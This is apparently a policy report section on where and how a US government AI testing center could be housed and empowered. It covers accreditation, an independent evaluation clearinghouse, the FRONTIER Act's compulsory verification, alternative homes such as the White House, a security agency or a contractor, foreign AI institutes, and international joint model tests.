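NVLAP accredits laboratories to use particular methods, but nobody yet knows how well most AI tests predict harm. A laboratory could keep its accreditation by correctly running a test that predicts harm poorly. NIST could reduce this problem by starting with narrow tasks, such as running published hacking challenges correctly, and adding others as the methods improve. But under NVLAP the customer chooses and pays the laboratory, so a developer could look for a lenient one.

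### The clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) tries to fix that conflict of interest. Under its plan, the government would oversee a clearinghouse that accredits evaluators against minimum standards. Developers that chose to join would pay fees to fund the evaluators' work. When a developer needed an audit, the clearinghouse would assign the evaluator, so evaluators would no longer have to please developers to get their next job.

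A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring their own pollution auditors, provides good evidence for this kind of arrangement. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that these auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The experiment changed several things at once, so assignment alone may not have been enough. A second laboratory could also recheck a smokestack reading much more easily than a judgment about an AI model.

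The audits in Gujarat were also compulsory, whereas the clearinghouse would be optional. A developer could stay out if it expected a bad result, or leave and stop paying fees if it got one. The Federation of American Scientists points to growing agreement among companies, researchers and both parties that independent testing is necessary, and to new laws in Europe and several states that rely on evaluations. Those laws could create demand for the clearinghouse if they specifically required its audits, as Virginia did with NIST's face recognition tests.

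Congress considered the idea for credit rating agencies in 2010, when the Senate voted to have a board assign them to the banks whose products they rated. The final law required a study first, and the board was never created.

### Compulsory access

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, first proposed compulsory duties in June 2026 in a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the center through fiscal year 2029, according to FedScoop. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the center would also have certified private "independent verification organizations" to audit developers. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with three sponsors from each party. Under this bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers, so NIST could continue its measurement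 work without deciding which organizations may audit developers.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains how the FRONTIER Act would work. A developer would have to retain a licensed verifier if, over three years, it had earned more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. Developers that broke the verification rules would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

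A suspension under the FRONTIER Act would follow a much clearer procedure than the June export controls did. The Secretary would have to state the basis for each order and the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify it. This procedure would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, though a Secretary might still invoke export law for a different reason.

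The weakest part of the FRONTIER Act is the standard that verifiers would apply, which is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but could cause a $10 trillion disaster. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but if the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails. No existing test can distinguish those two probabilities, so the result would depend on the judgment of a verifier paid by the developer. Fathom, a group that campaigns for private verifiers, replies that verifiers would compete to improve their methods and that the government could revoke the license of one whose work proved unreliable. But verifiers could also compete by being lenient, and revoking a license after a catastrophe would not undo the harm.

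Another common objection is that compulsory vetting would give the government a veto over new products. *Check Before Launch*, from the center-left think tank Third Way, answers that such a veto "is already the status quo" and that the aim is to bring independent oversight into development. It would let either private verifiers or the AI center do the vetting. If the center did it, it would need far more staff, and developers could no longer think of it as a laboratory they could safely confide in.

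Congress could instead create an independent AI commission, but the Supreme Court has made that less attractive. The Federation of American Scientists cites two decisions that limit agencies' independence and expertise. *Slaughter* arose after President Trump dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission, and *Loper Bright* ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. A new commission could have its own budget, but its members might be as easy to dismiss as the center's director.

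### The White House, a security agency or a contractor

The administration has already moved toward placing the center in the White House. In October, Reuters reported a plan to have three senior officials answer to the president's advisers. The center would keep its technical staff and voluntary agreements but work mainly for officials who make urgent security decisions. This would address the poor coordination the administration complained of.

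A security agency could offer more technical help. The Energy Department's laboratories, for example, have weapons experts, supercomputers and long experience with secrets. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a compulsory testing program in the department, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that released an advanced model without taking part.

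Outsiders couldn't check most of what such a program found. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, made this complaint about the White House's unpublished testing framework, saying that people outside the process would have to take the government's and the companies' word for what happened. The usual defense of secrecy, that some tests depend on classified facts, holds for nuclear weapons but much less for tests of a model's ability to write software or resist hijacking. The Energy Department could run the classified tests while NIST published the methods and results of the rest, which would preserve more of what makes NIST useful to hospitals and banks.

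A center run by a contractor could be more independent of politics. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research and development center, a laboratory that a private organization runs for the government under a long-term contract. NIST already sponsors one for cybersecurity, run by the nonprofit MITRE. That center's employees aren't civil servants, so it can pay them more, and a new administration can't easily replace them. But the Commerce Department would still control the proposed laboratory's money and assign its work. The laboratory would also help with export controls, which would give developers another reason to be careful about what they told it.

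### How other governments house their institutes

| Institute | Started | Home | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Science and technology ministry | None |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | None |
| EU AI Office | February 2024 | European Commission | Can demand records and access, and fine companies |

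The British institute's legal form leaves it about as exposed to politics as the American center. In November 2024 the technology secretary promised to make it an independent body by law, but no bill had appeared by the end of 2025. In February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and said it wouldn't work on bias or free speech. The institute has a stronger reputation for testing than most of its counterparts, probably because it has more money and could offer high salaries from the start. The American center could therefore learn more from its budget than from its legal form.

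Japan put its institute in an agency that already worked on software security, and about a dozen ministries and agencies help direct it. This shared control makes it hard for any one ministry to take over, but probably also slows difficult decisions. The arrangement has worked well for writing guidance, and the institute published guides to evaluation and red-teaming within about seven months. Singapore's institute is based at a university, which gives researchers some distance from ministers, while a separate government agency handles policy. Of the American proposals, the contractor-run laboratory is closest to Singapore's arrangement.

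The EU's AI Office has the powers that American reformers want, including compulsory access, but it is still short of expertise. In 2025 it offered outside groups contracts worth about €9 million to help test for chemical, biological, cyber and other risks. An American body with compulsory access would face the same shortage, and would be recruiting from the companies it inspected.

### Joint testing by the international network

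These institutes have worked together despite their different homes and powers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has given written advice on good practice and run three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first in November 2024. They tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on several languages, and on whether it made things up when answering from a supplied text. One aim was to learn how to make such tests reproducible.

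In 2025 the nine members other than the United States tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and nonviolent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, and had both people and an AI model grade the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI grader both varied between languages. An institute that tested only in English, or relied only on automatic grading, could therefore miss a weakness that affected millions of users.

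The third joint test covered AI agents and included fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. Because agents take many steps and use outside tools, the members had to agree on many details beyond the wording of a prompt, such as which tools an agent could use and how many attempts it got.
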